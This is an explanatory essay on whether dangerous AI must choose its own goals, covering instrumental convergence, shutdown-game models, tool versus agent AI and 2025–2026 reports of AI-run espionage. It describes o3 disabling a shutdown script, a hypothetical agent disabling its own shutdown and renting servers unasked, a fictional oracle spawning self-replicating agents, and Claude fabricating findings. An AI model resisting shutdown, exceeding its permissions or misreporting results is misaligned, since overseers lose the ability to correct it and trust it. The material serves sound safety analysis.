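# Whether dangerous AI must pursue goals of its own, and what current systems lack

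## What acting of one's own accord means for an AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Researchers disagree about whether such a system could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm to a large fraction of humanity or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Part of the disagreement is about motivation. Today's systems mostly start work when a person or a program gives them a task, and some people infer that such a system remains a tool however clever it becomes. They think AI becomes dangerous only when it chooses its own goal and pursues it unasked.

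The *prerequisite claim* is that an AGI without spontaneous goal pursuit cannot cause a catastrophe. *Spontaneous goal pursuit* means starting to act without a request, towards a final goal the system chose itself, and keeping to that goal over time. The claim is stronger than the view, which few would dispute, that a machine with its own goals is more worrying than one that waits for orders. One credible way for an AGI to do catastrophic harm while working on somebody else's goal would refute the prerequisite claim.

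### Models, agents and goals

The core of a current AI system is a *model*, a trained network that produces output when it receives input and does nothing between inputs. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools. An ordinary program gives the model a description of the task, the model writes an action (a command to run, a page to open), and the program carries out that action and feeds the result back as new input. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a limit. The model still runs only when it receives input, but the loop lets it take hundreds of steps towards one result.

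Saying that a system has a goal means predicting that it will change its actions when circumstances change, so as to reach the same result. That result is usually an *assigned goal*, which a person or an operator's instructions give to the system. While pursuing it, the system may adopt *instrumental goals*, which help it reach another goal. For example, an agent told to book a flight first has to find the traveller's passport number. A *final goal* is one that a system pursues for its own sake and not as a means to another. None of these terms implies that the system has feelings.

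The phrase "of its own accord" covers three separate questions: who started the activity, who chose the goal, and how long the goal lasts if nobody renews it. A burglar alarm goes off without a request and a thermostat holds one temperature for years, but neither device chose its goal.

### One job, four systems

Suppose a small company uses an AI model to help keep its website running. In the simplest arrangement, when the site fails, an administrator pastes the error log into a chat window and the model replies with a fix. The model does nothing more unless someone asks again.

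The company then replaces the chat window with an agent. The owner gives it one instruction, to keep the site running, and sets a timer to start it every five minutes. Each time, the agent checks the site, restarts the server if it has crashed, and stops. The timer triggers these checks even at three on a Sunday morning, when no one has asked for anything.

A more capable agent looks for anything that could take the site down. It deletes old files because the disk keeps filling up, and it rents a second server on the company's card in case the first one fails. It also finds a maintenance script that will end the agent's process at midnight, and it disables the script because it couldn't restart servers after being shut down. The owner didn't ask for any of these steps, but each one helps keep the site running, which is what the owner asked for.

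The last system runs continuously, without waiting for anyone. It starts gathering computing time for its own sake and continues after the owner cancels the website job.

| System | Who started the activity | Who chose the goal | How long the goal lasts unrenewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers when asked | The administrator, every time | The administrator | One reply |
| Pursues an assigned goal | The owner once, then a timer | The owner | Until the owner cancels it |
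| Adds instrumental goals | The owner once, then a timer | The owner chose the main goal, the system its subgoals | Until the owner cancels it, if the system has left the owner able to |
| Chooses its own final goal | The system | The system | Indefinitely |

Only the system in the last row pursues goals spontaneously. Most of the argument over whether dangerous AI must pursue goals of its own concerns the agent that disabled the script.

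### Why intelligence need not bring ambition

The best-known reassuring argument comes from Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and apply it in pursuit of a goal, and that it does not supply the goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which wired the urge to survive into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through that process, so they have no survival instinct and no resulting urge to dominate. LeCun and Zador also conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies while the males fight over mates, and that orangutans are clever and largely solitary.

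The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same distinction in *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from a 2018 book: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that human reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals because a competitive process produced it. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an old American comic strip, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker also doubts that a hostile AGI could achieve much, since it would have no factories, materials or energy without human cooperation. This second argument is about power, so it applies whether or not the machine has its own goals.

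Neither text quite defends the claim that an AI must pursue goals of its own to be dangerous. LeCun and Zador think people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and their worst case is a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots under human command. That would be a catastrophe even though the robots would not have chosen any of it. The evolutionary argument supports only the narrower claim that an AI will not develop a lust for power just by getting smarter. LeCun has remained confident overall. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that view in October 2026, some months after agents under test had attacked outsiders.

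### The machine that fetches coffee

The standard reply accepts nearly all of the evolutionary argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summed up the reply as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, quotes the line.

Suppose a robot values a delivered coffee at 1 and everything else at 0, and there is a 5% chance that someone switches it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.95. If it disables the switch first, its expected value is 1 minus any loss from the detour, so disabling the switch is the better plan whenever that loss is less than 0.05. This result doesn't depend on the robot fearing death, and a person chose its goal. Pinker's answer to stories of machines that take their orders too literally is that a brilliant system would understand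 what people meant. That answer does not quite cover this case, because the robot may understand perfectly well that its owner would object but have an objective that gives the objection no weight.

Steve Omohundro (2008) had already made the argument in a general form, using the example of a chess robot. Omohundro argued that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro reasoned that a robot can't play chess while it is off, and that more space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that a nine-year-old nephew can easily explain to his friends why the robot would protect itself, but that very smart adults still dispute it.

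In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which is very close to Pinker's view. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with widely different final goals will tend to adopt the same few intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their present goals intact. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to file them. An AI with no survival instinct could protect itself for the same kind of reason. So even if LeCun and Zador are entirely right about evolution, that doesn't answer Bostrom's argument.

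One better objection, from Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), is that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess moves it searches. Pulling the plug is not a chess move, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to consider it. This seems correct for a chess engine, but it fails for an agent that can run commands on the computer that hosts it, because that agent can act on its own off switch. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests of such agents. In one, by the research group Palisade Research, models worked through maths problems after a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Claude and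 Gemini models nearly always complied. The researchers built the scenario to provoke resistance, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they do show that a model with an assigned task and no survival instinct can interfere with its own shutdown, and that models differ considerably in whether they do so.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises another objection in *Instrumental Convergence?*, which uses decision theory to examine the thesis and concludes that it establishes less than Bostrom thought. A system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for hoarded resources or a better mind, since acquiring them would delay the milk. Gallow still finds some bias, across randomly chosen goals, towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and keeping options open. This bias is a reason for some worry, but on its own it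 falls well short of making catastrophe the default outcome.

Trained systems may also pursue their goals within ordinary limits. Someone who wants a coffee does not order ten cups to raise the odds that one arrives. Whether an AI told to fetch coffee will show similar restraint or try to secure it by any means depends on its training, and the instrumental argument alone is not enough to predict which it will do.

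### Whether the brakes are easy to build

LeCun answered the coffee argument in a public exchange with Russell in 2019. He pointed out that the robot's reason to stay on disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the objective. Cars, similarly, have brakes because they would kill people without them. In the example above, a penalty of more than 0.05 for touching the switch would be a sufficient safeguard. Russell replied that designers get objectives wrong all the time, citing Facebook, which had maximised clicks and later had to stop. LeCun saw that episode as a normal correction.

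By this stage the dispute is no longer about spontaneity. LeCun now predicts that engineers will notice and remove any reason a machine has to resist its operators, rather than arguing that a machine with an assigned goal has no such reason.

*The Off-Switch Game* models a robot that can let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot has a plan whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the human will block the plan when U is negative and allow it otherwise, waiting has an expected value of 6, so the robot gains by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that,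 with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two options and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Now suppose the robot is certain that U is 10, and the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten. Waiting is worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10, so the robot does better to bypass the human. Sometimes that is the right design, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

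The two versions of the game differ only in the robot's certainty and the human's reliability. Who started the robot and whose interests it serves are the same in both. Work on such designs continues. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers making shutdown the system's primary goal, with useful work as the fallback for a system too weak to shut itself down, but concedes that the idea needs further development. Such safeguards may well be buildable, but they are not yet standard.

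### Whose goal is a subgoal?

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, defines autonomy differently. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* describes an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals and tries to achieve them, "possibly as subgoals of human-provided goals". Because subgoals count, the website agent is autonomous once it decides to disable the maintenance script, even though the owner started it and it serves only the owner's wish. Bengio reserves the term full autonomy for an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce, and calls that the most dangerous case. But in Bengio's examples, the lesser kind is enough to cause serious harm. In one, an AI ordered to fix climate change designs a virus to reduce the human population.

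Under the stricter definition, which demands a self-chosen final goal, the prerequisite claim holds only if every way an AI might come to hold power over people involves such a goal. An AI might seek power as a means to something else, as in the coffee argument, or for its own sake. It might also gain power without seeking it, because people hand it over. For example, a trading system could amass a fortune for its owners without understanding what the money does to anyone else. Only an AI that seeks power for its own sake comes close to spontaneous goal pursuit, and even that AI may not have chosen its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent that confuses reward with progress towards reward can turn a means into an end. In its example, a human wants an agent to shut down. The agent collects a little proxy reward for each step towards shutting down, so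 it has a reason to stay on and keep taking steps. Staying on becomes an end in itself, though neither the human nor the agent selected it.

These are cases of *misalignment*, in which a system pursues something its developers or users did not intend, or of people giving up control without noticing. *Misuse*, in which people use an AI to do harm, requires even less of the machine. Bengio thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI is a person with the skills and means who builds one in order to destroy humanity. That person would both start the system and give it its goal. On the strict definition, the claim that an AI must act of its own accord to be dangerous looks false in principle. Defenders of the claim can still argue that safeguards will hold or that machines will stay too weak to matter, but those arguments don't depend on whether the machine acts of its own accord.

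Bengio's broader definition makes the claim much more plausible, at least for takeovers that an AI plans itself, since a system that never forms a subgoal could hardly outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it. But the claim is then not very reassuring, because any agent that plans its own intermediate steps already meets the condition. Anyone who holds the claim in this form also has to explain why a malicious person could not do catastrophic harm with answers from an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions.

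## A machine that only answers questions

A person starts every exchange with an oracle and chooses every goal. If the prerequisite claim is true, an oracle cannot cause a catastrophe, however good its answers become.

### A map that drives nowhere

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for building AGI this way in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the Singularity Institute was a charity that wanted to give a future superintelligent machine goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent, when most software isn't one. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the suggestion can change the settings or ignore it. The program gains nothing if the user takes the route,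 so it has no incentive to mislead anyone.

Karnofsky called an AGI of this kind a *tool AI*. Tools and agents both first calculate the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A in a form people can follow, with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, and Karnofsky expected that they could do the same in an AGI and leave the execution out.

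Some critics objected that a machine must gather data in order to score its options, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its existing data as fixed and, if more would help, displays a suggestion to collect some. Others expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought this would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky doubted both points, and saw no reason why a tool couldn't go through a set number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. He thought security measures were the remedy for people who would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals.

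Karnofsky still described tools as dangerous, though much less so than agents. His position is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that AI must pursue goals of its own to be dangerous.

### Why the answers may be hard to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the proposal sounds simple in English but would be hard to program. Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a loop that scores every possible action and reports the one with the highest score. Even a route planner can't do that, because there are too many routes, so it uses shortcuts that find a good route without checking most of the others. Harder problems need better shortcuts, which somebody has to invent. It took 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position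 in 20 or fewer. A machine that beats people at such problems must do original research and write its own programs. Its suggestions will then depend on the methods it has found as well as on P, so even a user who has specified P perfectly may not foresee what kind of plan it will suggest.

Displaying the plan is also difficult. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its owner asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, which is a better check than Yudkowsky allows. But making the protein carries out the first part of the plan, which is safe only if that part can't cause the harm itself.

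Yudkowsky also borrows an example from a forum commenter. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that the patient will soon die whatever anyone does. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the prediction proves accurate.

This failure requires a machine that chooses its answer based on what will happen after someone reads it. Suppose one plan would yield 1,000 paperclips but sounds so alarming that only one user in ten would follow it, while a milder plan would yield 400 and nine in ten would follow it. A program that scores plans by what they would yield if followed ranks the first higher, by 1,000 to 400, and making that plan sound milder would not raise its score. A program that scores plans by the expected result of displaying them ranks the second higher, by 360 to 100. This program could raise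 the first plan's score to 900 by hiding the alarming part, if nine in ten users then followed it.

Karnofsky's tool is meant to be the first program, but it also has to summarise its plans. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, argued that writing these summaries is nearly the whole problem. If the machine prefers summaries that people in the future would agree were good, it could rank first a plan to lobotomise everyone, summarised as "cure all humans", because people would no longer be able to disagree.

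In the comments, Karnofsky proposed that the machine print its plan and use fixed routines to answer questions about it. People would look for harm, adjust the program and try again until a plan looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that people who ask about a plan's effects want to know about the ones they care about. Two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house may differ only in whether her music collection survives. If the program isn't designed to treat the music as important, its reports on the two plans will look the same, and a report that listed every effect would never end. Karnofsky answered that developers routinely build displays that make unfamiliar calculations usable, and asked why they couldn't do the same for AGI.

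Chatbots later gave Karnofsky's view some support. They were far more general than Google Maps, and for some years they did little except answer questions. They also explain their suggestions in fluent English, but an explanation can still leave out something important, like the music collection.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares tools with oracles, genies and sovereigns, and Katja Grace summarises the comparison for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). A tool is software that nobody designed to pursue goals. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world without waiting for commands, possibly towards distant objectives. Grace points out that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign. In the earlier website example, the chat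 window is an oracle, while the agent that looks for anything that might take the site down is close to a sovereign, although its owner chose the goal.

Bostrom doesn't think the types differ in what they can ultimately achieve, because each can more or less imitate the others. If someone keeps asking an oracle what a sovereign would do and carries out every answer, the two together behave much like a sovereign. The types differ in where people get a chance to intervene. A genie seems more dangerous than an oracle, and anyone who plans to lock a genie away might as well ask it for blueprints. But people can misuse an oracle that works as intended. Bostrom notes that it could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that it offers little protection against an operator's foolishness.

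Bostrom doubts that lacking goals makes a tool safe. A tool as capable as an AGI would have to run powerful searches, and these could go wrong in two ways. A search for a solution may produce one that meets the user's stated criterion in a way nobody wanted. When the program searches for a good way to organise its own work, it may arrive at a plan that calls for more computing power and begin to behave like an agent that gathers resources. Bostrom suggests that it may be better to build agents on purpose, since an explicit agent structure can make a system more predictable. The program can gather resources only if it can act on the computers around it, which developers can prevent, but the danger of an unwanted solution arises whenever someone uses what the search produces.

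A genie or a sovereign could also describe its plan in advance and ask for consent. Grace argues that such a preview helps only when the machine knows that some feature of the outcome might bother people but isn't sure it would. If the machine is wrong about what people value and has no sign of its error, it will probably leave the important detail out of the preview.

### Paperclips by tomorrow

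*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story by a forum writer using the name Veedrac, illustrates the danger of unwanted solutions. It describes a language model with better intuition than any person who has ever lived. The model has no wants and no memory, can manage about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time, and doesn't know what day it is. These traits reassure its owner, who has read the arguments about AI safety. The owner needs a lot of paperclips by the next day and asks how to get them. The model recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a program a few lines long.

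The program prompts a language model for a list of ways to get paperclips. For each idea, it prompts the model again for code to carry it out, then runs that code without showing it to anyone. To write this program, the model only has to have learned that language models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas may work better than trying one. It needs no hidden motive. It has to guess the command for calling a copy of itself, and the command it writes is incorrect.

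Armstrong had given a more general reason to expect such answers in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). The best plan makes the best use of whatever the owner has, including a very capable AI. A search for the best plan will therefore tend to find plans in which the AI does more of the work.

In Veedrac's story, the owner reads the program, sees that it would run unpredictable code, and declines to run it. Veedrac then imagines that the owner does run it. The program might crash or place many orders for paperclips, but it might also go further. One call to the model returns code that tracks the time remaining, and another returns a rewritten copy of the whole program with better coordination. Copies spread to other computers on the local network, using earlier users' commands from the system's history. One copy starts saving its results in a database, becomes better organised than the rest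 and shuts them down. The result is a self-improving agent that tries to get paperclips, although the model inside it is no smarter than before and still has no wants.

Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, because it recommends using somebody else's model. The owner then asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory. The model helps to invent self-replicating nanotechnology, and without anyone having to build an AI agent, the owner now has a machine that would kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong string of bits.

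### Where the story can fail

The story only works if the search is very strong. Veedrac concedes that a weaker model would write code that crashes. No model can supply a design for nanotechnology if finding one takes years of experiments. Pinker's point that a machine needs factories and materials also applies. Nobody can settle by argument alone how much harm a person could do with good answers.

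The argument also assumes that the best answer includes something dangerous. A request for "lots" of paperclips has no upper limit, which favours ever larger schemes. But someone who needs 500 by tomorrow does best to order them, and a network of agents would only add delay, as hoarding would for Gallow's milk-fetcher. Developers also train language models largely on ordinary text and on answers that people rated well, not to give the most effective answer imaginable, and raters can mark down a program that runs code nobody has read. Veedrac concedes that the model's training didn't aim at answers so much better than the examples. The premise that a model would give the most effective answer seems the easiest to deny, though less so for a model that developers train mainly to get results.

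A person then has to run the output. Veedrac accepts that refusing is easy in the story because the model isn't trying to get its program run, whereas an intelligent agent with that aim would make refusing much harder. This is a real advantage of oracles, and Karnofsky claimed the same one for tools. But it protects only careful users. If 10,000 people received such a program and each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of running it, the chance that nobody ran it would be about one in 22,000. The program is a crude version of the loop that turns a model into an agent, and people now start such loops on purpose every day.

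Weak checking matters most when the answer is hard to understand. The paperclip program is short, and anyone who reads it can see that it will go on to run code nobody has read. A careful owner could refuse to run it for that reason alone, or have it display each piece of code before running it. Neither precaution would help much with a design that nobody understands well enough to predict.

If someone gave Deep Blue unlimited resources and commanded it to improve its chess by taking over the internet, the result could be a catastrophe, but Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, would blame the insane human decision rather than the machine. This seems right about responsibility, but Bruiger also concedes that a machine with no goals of its own could be the means of a catastrophe. And the human decision need not be insane, since the owner in Veedrac's scenario only asks an ordinary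 question and then carelessly decides to run the answer.

The owner supplies the final goal throughout the story. If events like these are possible, the prerequisite claim is false on the strict definition of spontaneous goal pursuit. On Bengio's broader definition, which counts subgoals, the network of paperclip programs is autonomous, so that version of the story is consistent with the claim, but the nanotechnology version would still contradict it.

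### Whether a chess program could come to want something else

Some people also worry that an oracle might improve until it becomes an agent, without anybody building an agent around it. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020) that this cannot happen to a specialised system. They are disputing Bostrom's suggestion that agent-like behaviour could emerge spontaneously from powerful search.

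They start from the standard philosophical account of action, on which an agent needs both beliefs and desires. Better beliefs don't give an agent desires, just as a better map doesn't give anyone a destination. In their sense, an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything. They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it combines with different beliefs to produce different desires, such as a desire to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is some nearby. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, desires only to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it had the more productive desire to win chess matches, then given suitable beliefs it would try to persuade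 people to play.

The argument depends on how a system gets new desires. Looking out of the window can show someone whether it is raining, but not whether to want rain. So a new desire has to come either from an existing desire or from an outside influence. Jebari and Lundborg add that an existing desire cannot produce one more productive than itself. For example, the desire for a winning position in chess can produce a desire to advance a particular pawn, but not the other way round. A system with only unproductive desires will therefore never become a general agent by itself, however much it learns.

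This is persuasive for AlphaZero, and it fits the earlier objection that pulling the plug is not a chess move. But the step about derived desires is doubtful. A person who wants only to attend one concert may come to want money, and wanting money can direct behaviour in almost any situation. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that the desire to attend the concert was productive all along, as they say of the desire to make as many paperclips as possible. But then how productive a desire is depends on what the system knows and can do. AlphaZero, for example, acts only within its game largely because it represents nothing else.

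A language model represents a great deal, since its training text covers nearly every subject. Its disposition to give helpful answers, if that counts as a desire, also operates in nearly every situation. Training produced that disposition, which is consistent with Jebari and Lundborg's argument. They rule out only changes from within, and they list programmers and natural selection as outside sources of productive desires. They expect selection to be slow unless researchers guide it, but researchers do guide training. Researchers choose the data and the scoring but not every disposition that results, so a model could acquire a productive desire that nobody intended.

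The paper treats this as a separate scenario, in which researchers build a general agent while believing it to be a specialised one. Its example is a machine whose goal is to produce pig iron from ore. The machine is harmless while it is stupid, but later learns that there is a lot of ore under human settlements. Jebari and Lundborg think that only someone who wanted a general agent would probably build such a machine. They don't argue this in full, and many developers now do want general agents.

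The argument is a good reason to doubt that a route planner will develop goals of its own. It doesn't apply to the paperclip program, because the goal comes from the owner's question and the model never develops a new one.

### Users, answers and what happens to them

How dangerous an oracle is depends first on who can question it. The better its answers, the more it can make up for the skill a would-be poisoner lacks. Bostrom considers an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts disastrous consequences. This would stop some malicious or foolish users. But such an oracle has to predict what people will do with its answers and choose its output accordingly, which brings back part of the problem in the example of the despairing patient.

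Another remedy is to allow only yes-or-no answers. Each answer reveals little, but a user can ask many questions. At eight bits per character, 16,000 answers are enough to spell out a page of 2,000 characters, and a short program could ask the questions automatically. The restriction therefore also needs a limit on the number of questions.

Users also have to decide which answers to trust. Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are hard to find but easy to verify, and a user who can check every step of a proof doesn't need to trust its source. Asking several oracles the same question may also expose a mistake, unless they all make the same one. A plan for reorganising an economy is much harder to check, and people might discover its flaws only after carrying it out.

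Finally, someone has to decide how much to check. Karnofsky expected people to skip some reviews of a tool's proposals once the tool had proved reliable. Grace notes that oversight is slow if a person has to understand every decision, and that closely supervised systems may be unable to compete with more autonomous ones. When a program carries out each answer before anyone has read it, the oracle performs the first step of Karnofsky's agent and the program performs the second.

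## A hacking campaign run by AI for human spies

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed that spies had built an automated system around Claude and used it to break into computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

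### Who decided what

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. In a shorter account, Anthropic says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

| Stage | What people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Named the organisation | Almost nothing |
| Looking for a way in | Gave the order | Surveyed the network, found weak points and prepared the attack |
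| Breaking in | Read the findings and gave the go-ahead | Carried out the attack |
| Going further inside | Approved the use of stolen login details | Worked out which details opened which systems |
| Taking data | Approved what to take | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. These figures measure the amount of work but are a poor measure of its importance, because there would have been no target and no break-in without the few minutes of human work.

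Claude worked quickly, made most of the technical choices, and could resume a campaign after a break without anyone having to reconstruct its progress. The spies set the purpose, and Claude didn't need to share it or even know who its users were.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

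### Doubts about the 90%

Some outside experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's independence. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described the operation as "a hybrid model" under human direction. She doubted the 90% figure because linking the phases of a complex attack is difficult without human checks, and she thought existing scripts could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial but found it new and frightening that the AI had largely coordinated them itself.

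Other critics, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let others recognise the attack. The complaint is fair. Nearly all the evidence for the percentage comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking both powerful and vigilant. LeCun told a US senator alarmed by the news that he was being manipulated by people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies.

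*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Google's analysts had found an attack with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. The data they recovered pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. The difficulty Mitrokotsa described lasted only about a year, but if this was the first such attack, she was right that the 2025 campaign still depended on people.

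The exact percentage has limited bearing on whether dangerous AI must pursue goals of its own. Even if Claude had done all the tactical work, the spies would still have started the campaign and chosen its goal, and if it did only half, the spying required even less initiative from it. The sceptics' more damaging point is that ordinary scripts might have done as well, in which case the AI added little to the harm.

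### Larger thefts in 2026

That point became harder to defend the following year. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes an espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. It took email records from at least eight organisations. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government authority.

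AI agents automated much of this operation. When security products began to detect the group's tools, agents rebuilt them without waiting for a new order, and the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. The agents showed more initiative than Claude did in 2025, but it was the same kind the website agent shows when it restarts a crashed server at three in the morning, because people had decided whom to spy on and why.

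According to Anthropic, the method it disclosed in 2025 has since spread to every type of attacker it investigates, from state services to lone individuals. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes one person who used a dozen agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models repeatedly refused to do the hacking itself, which pushed the attacker towards weaker models running on rented hardware.

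The most prominent case is the least certain. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times story of 4 December 2026. US officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several agencies' networks, including some used by the CIA and FBI. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that the CIA system was unclassified, that investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained particularly sensitive information, and that China denies involvement.

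### From theft to catastrophe

Stealing secrets, even on this scale, is far less harmful than an attack on a large fraction of humanity. The argument that misuse could go that far is that AI removes malicious people's need for skilled helpers, who can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. If a plot needs 50 specialists and each independently has a 5% chance of informing on it, the chance that at least one does so is about 92%. If AI replaces 45 of them, the chance falls to about 23%. In practice, using AI also carries risks for the plotters, since some models refuse and a developer may be watching, as Anthropic was.

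Helpers also don't have to know what they are helping with. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research. They contributed to a goal they had neither chosen nor been told about, and an AI can do the same.

Biology is also the field where a small group might do the most damage, because a pathogen that passes between people keeps spreading without further effort from whoever released it. The AI doesn't have to act at all here, since a malicious person could use an oracle as a tutor and supply all the initiative themselves.

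Such a person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so good advice removes only part of the difficulty. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support weapons development. It does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases therefore don't show that AI has brought anyone close to a biological attack. But the obstacles to an attack are a lack of skill, materials or access, and an AI's lack of goals of its own does not keep those obstacles in place.

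The same report describes a more direct use of AI for killing. Freelancers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. They designed the drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They had tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. The swarm is a small, unfinished version of the robot armies that LeCun and Zador gave as their worst case.

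### Obedience and rebellion

*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that an obedient AI may be more dangerous than a rebellious one. Its title refers to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew to complete its mission. Its real-world examples include trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash and a YouTube recommender that promoted controversy because it kept people watching. It also mentions military simulations suggesting that drones might disable their communication links if those links interfered with a mission.

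In nearly all of these examples, people specified a goal badly and got something they didn't want, whereas the spies asked for what they wanted and sometimes got it. Their campaign arguably supports the Brookings thesis better than the commentary's own examples do. Pinker's brilliant system that understands what people mean wouldn't prevent this kind of misuse, because a Claude that understood the spies better would only have been more useful to them.

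The comparison with rebellion is harder to accept. The commentary's example of a rebellious machine is Skynet from the *Terminator* films, so it has no real rebellions to compare with the harm done by obedient systems. Obedience may look worse so far mainly because machines have mostly obeyed. Obedience also has an advantage the commentary doesn't mention, since an obedient machine stops when someone with authority over it tells it to.

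### One model, two versions

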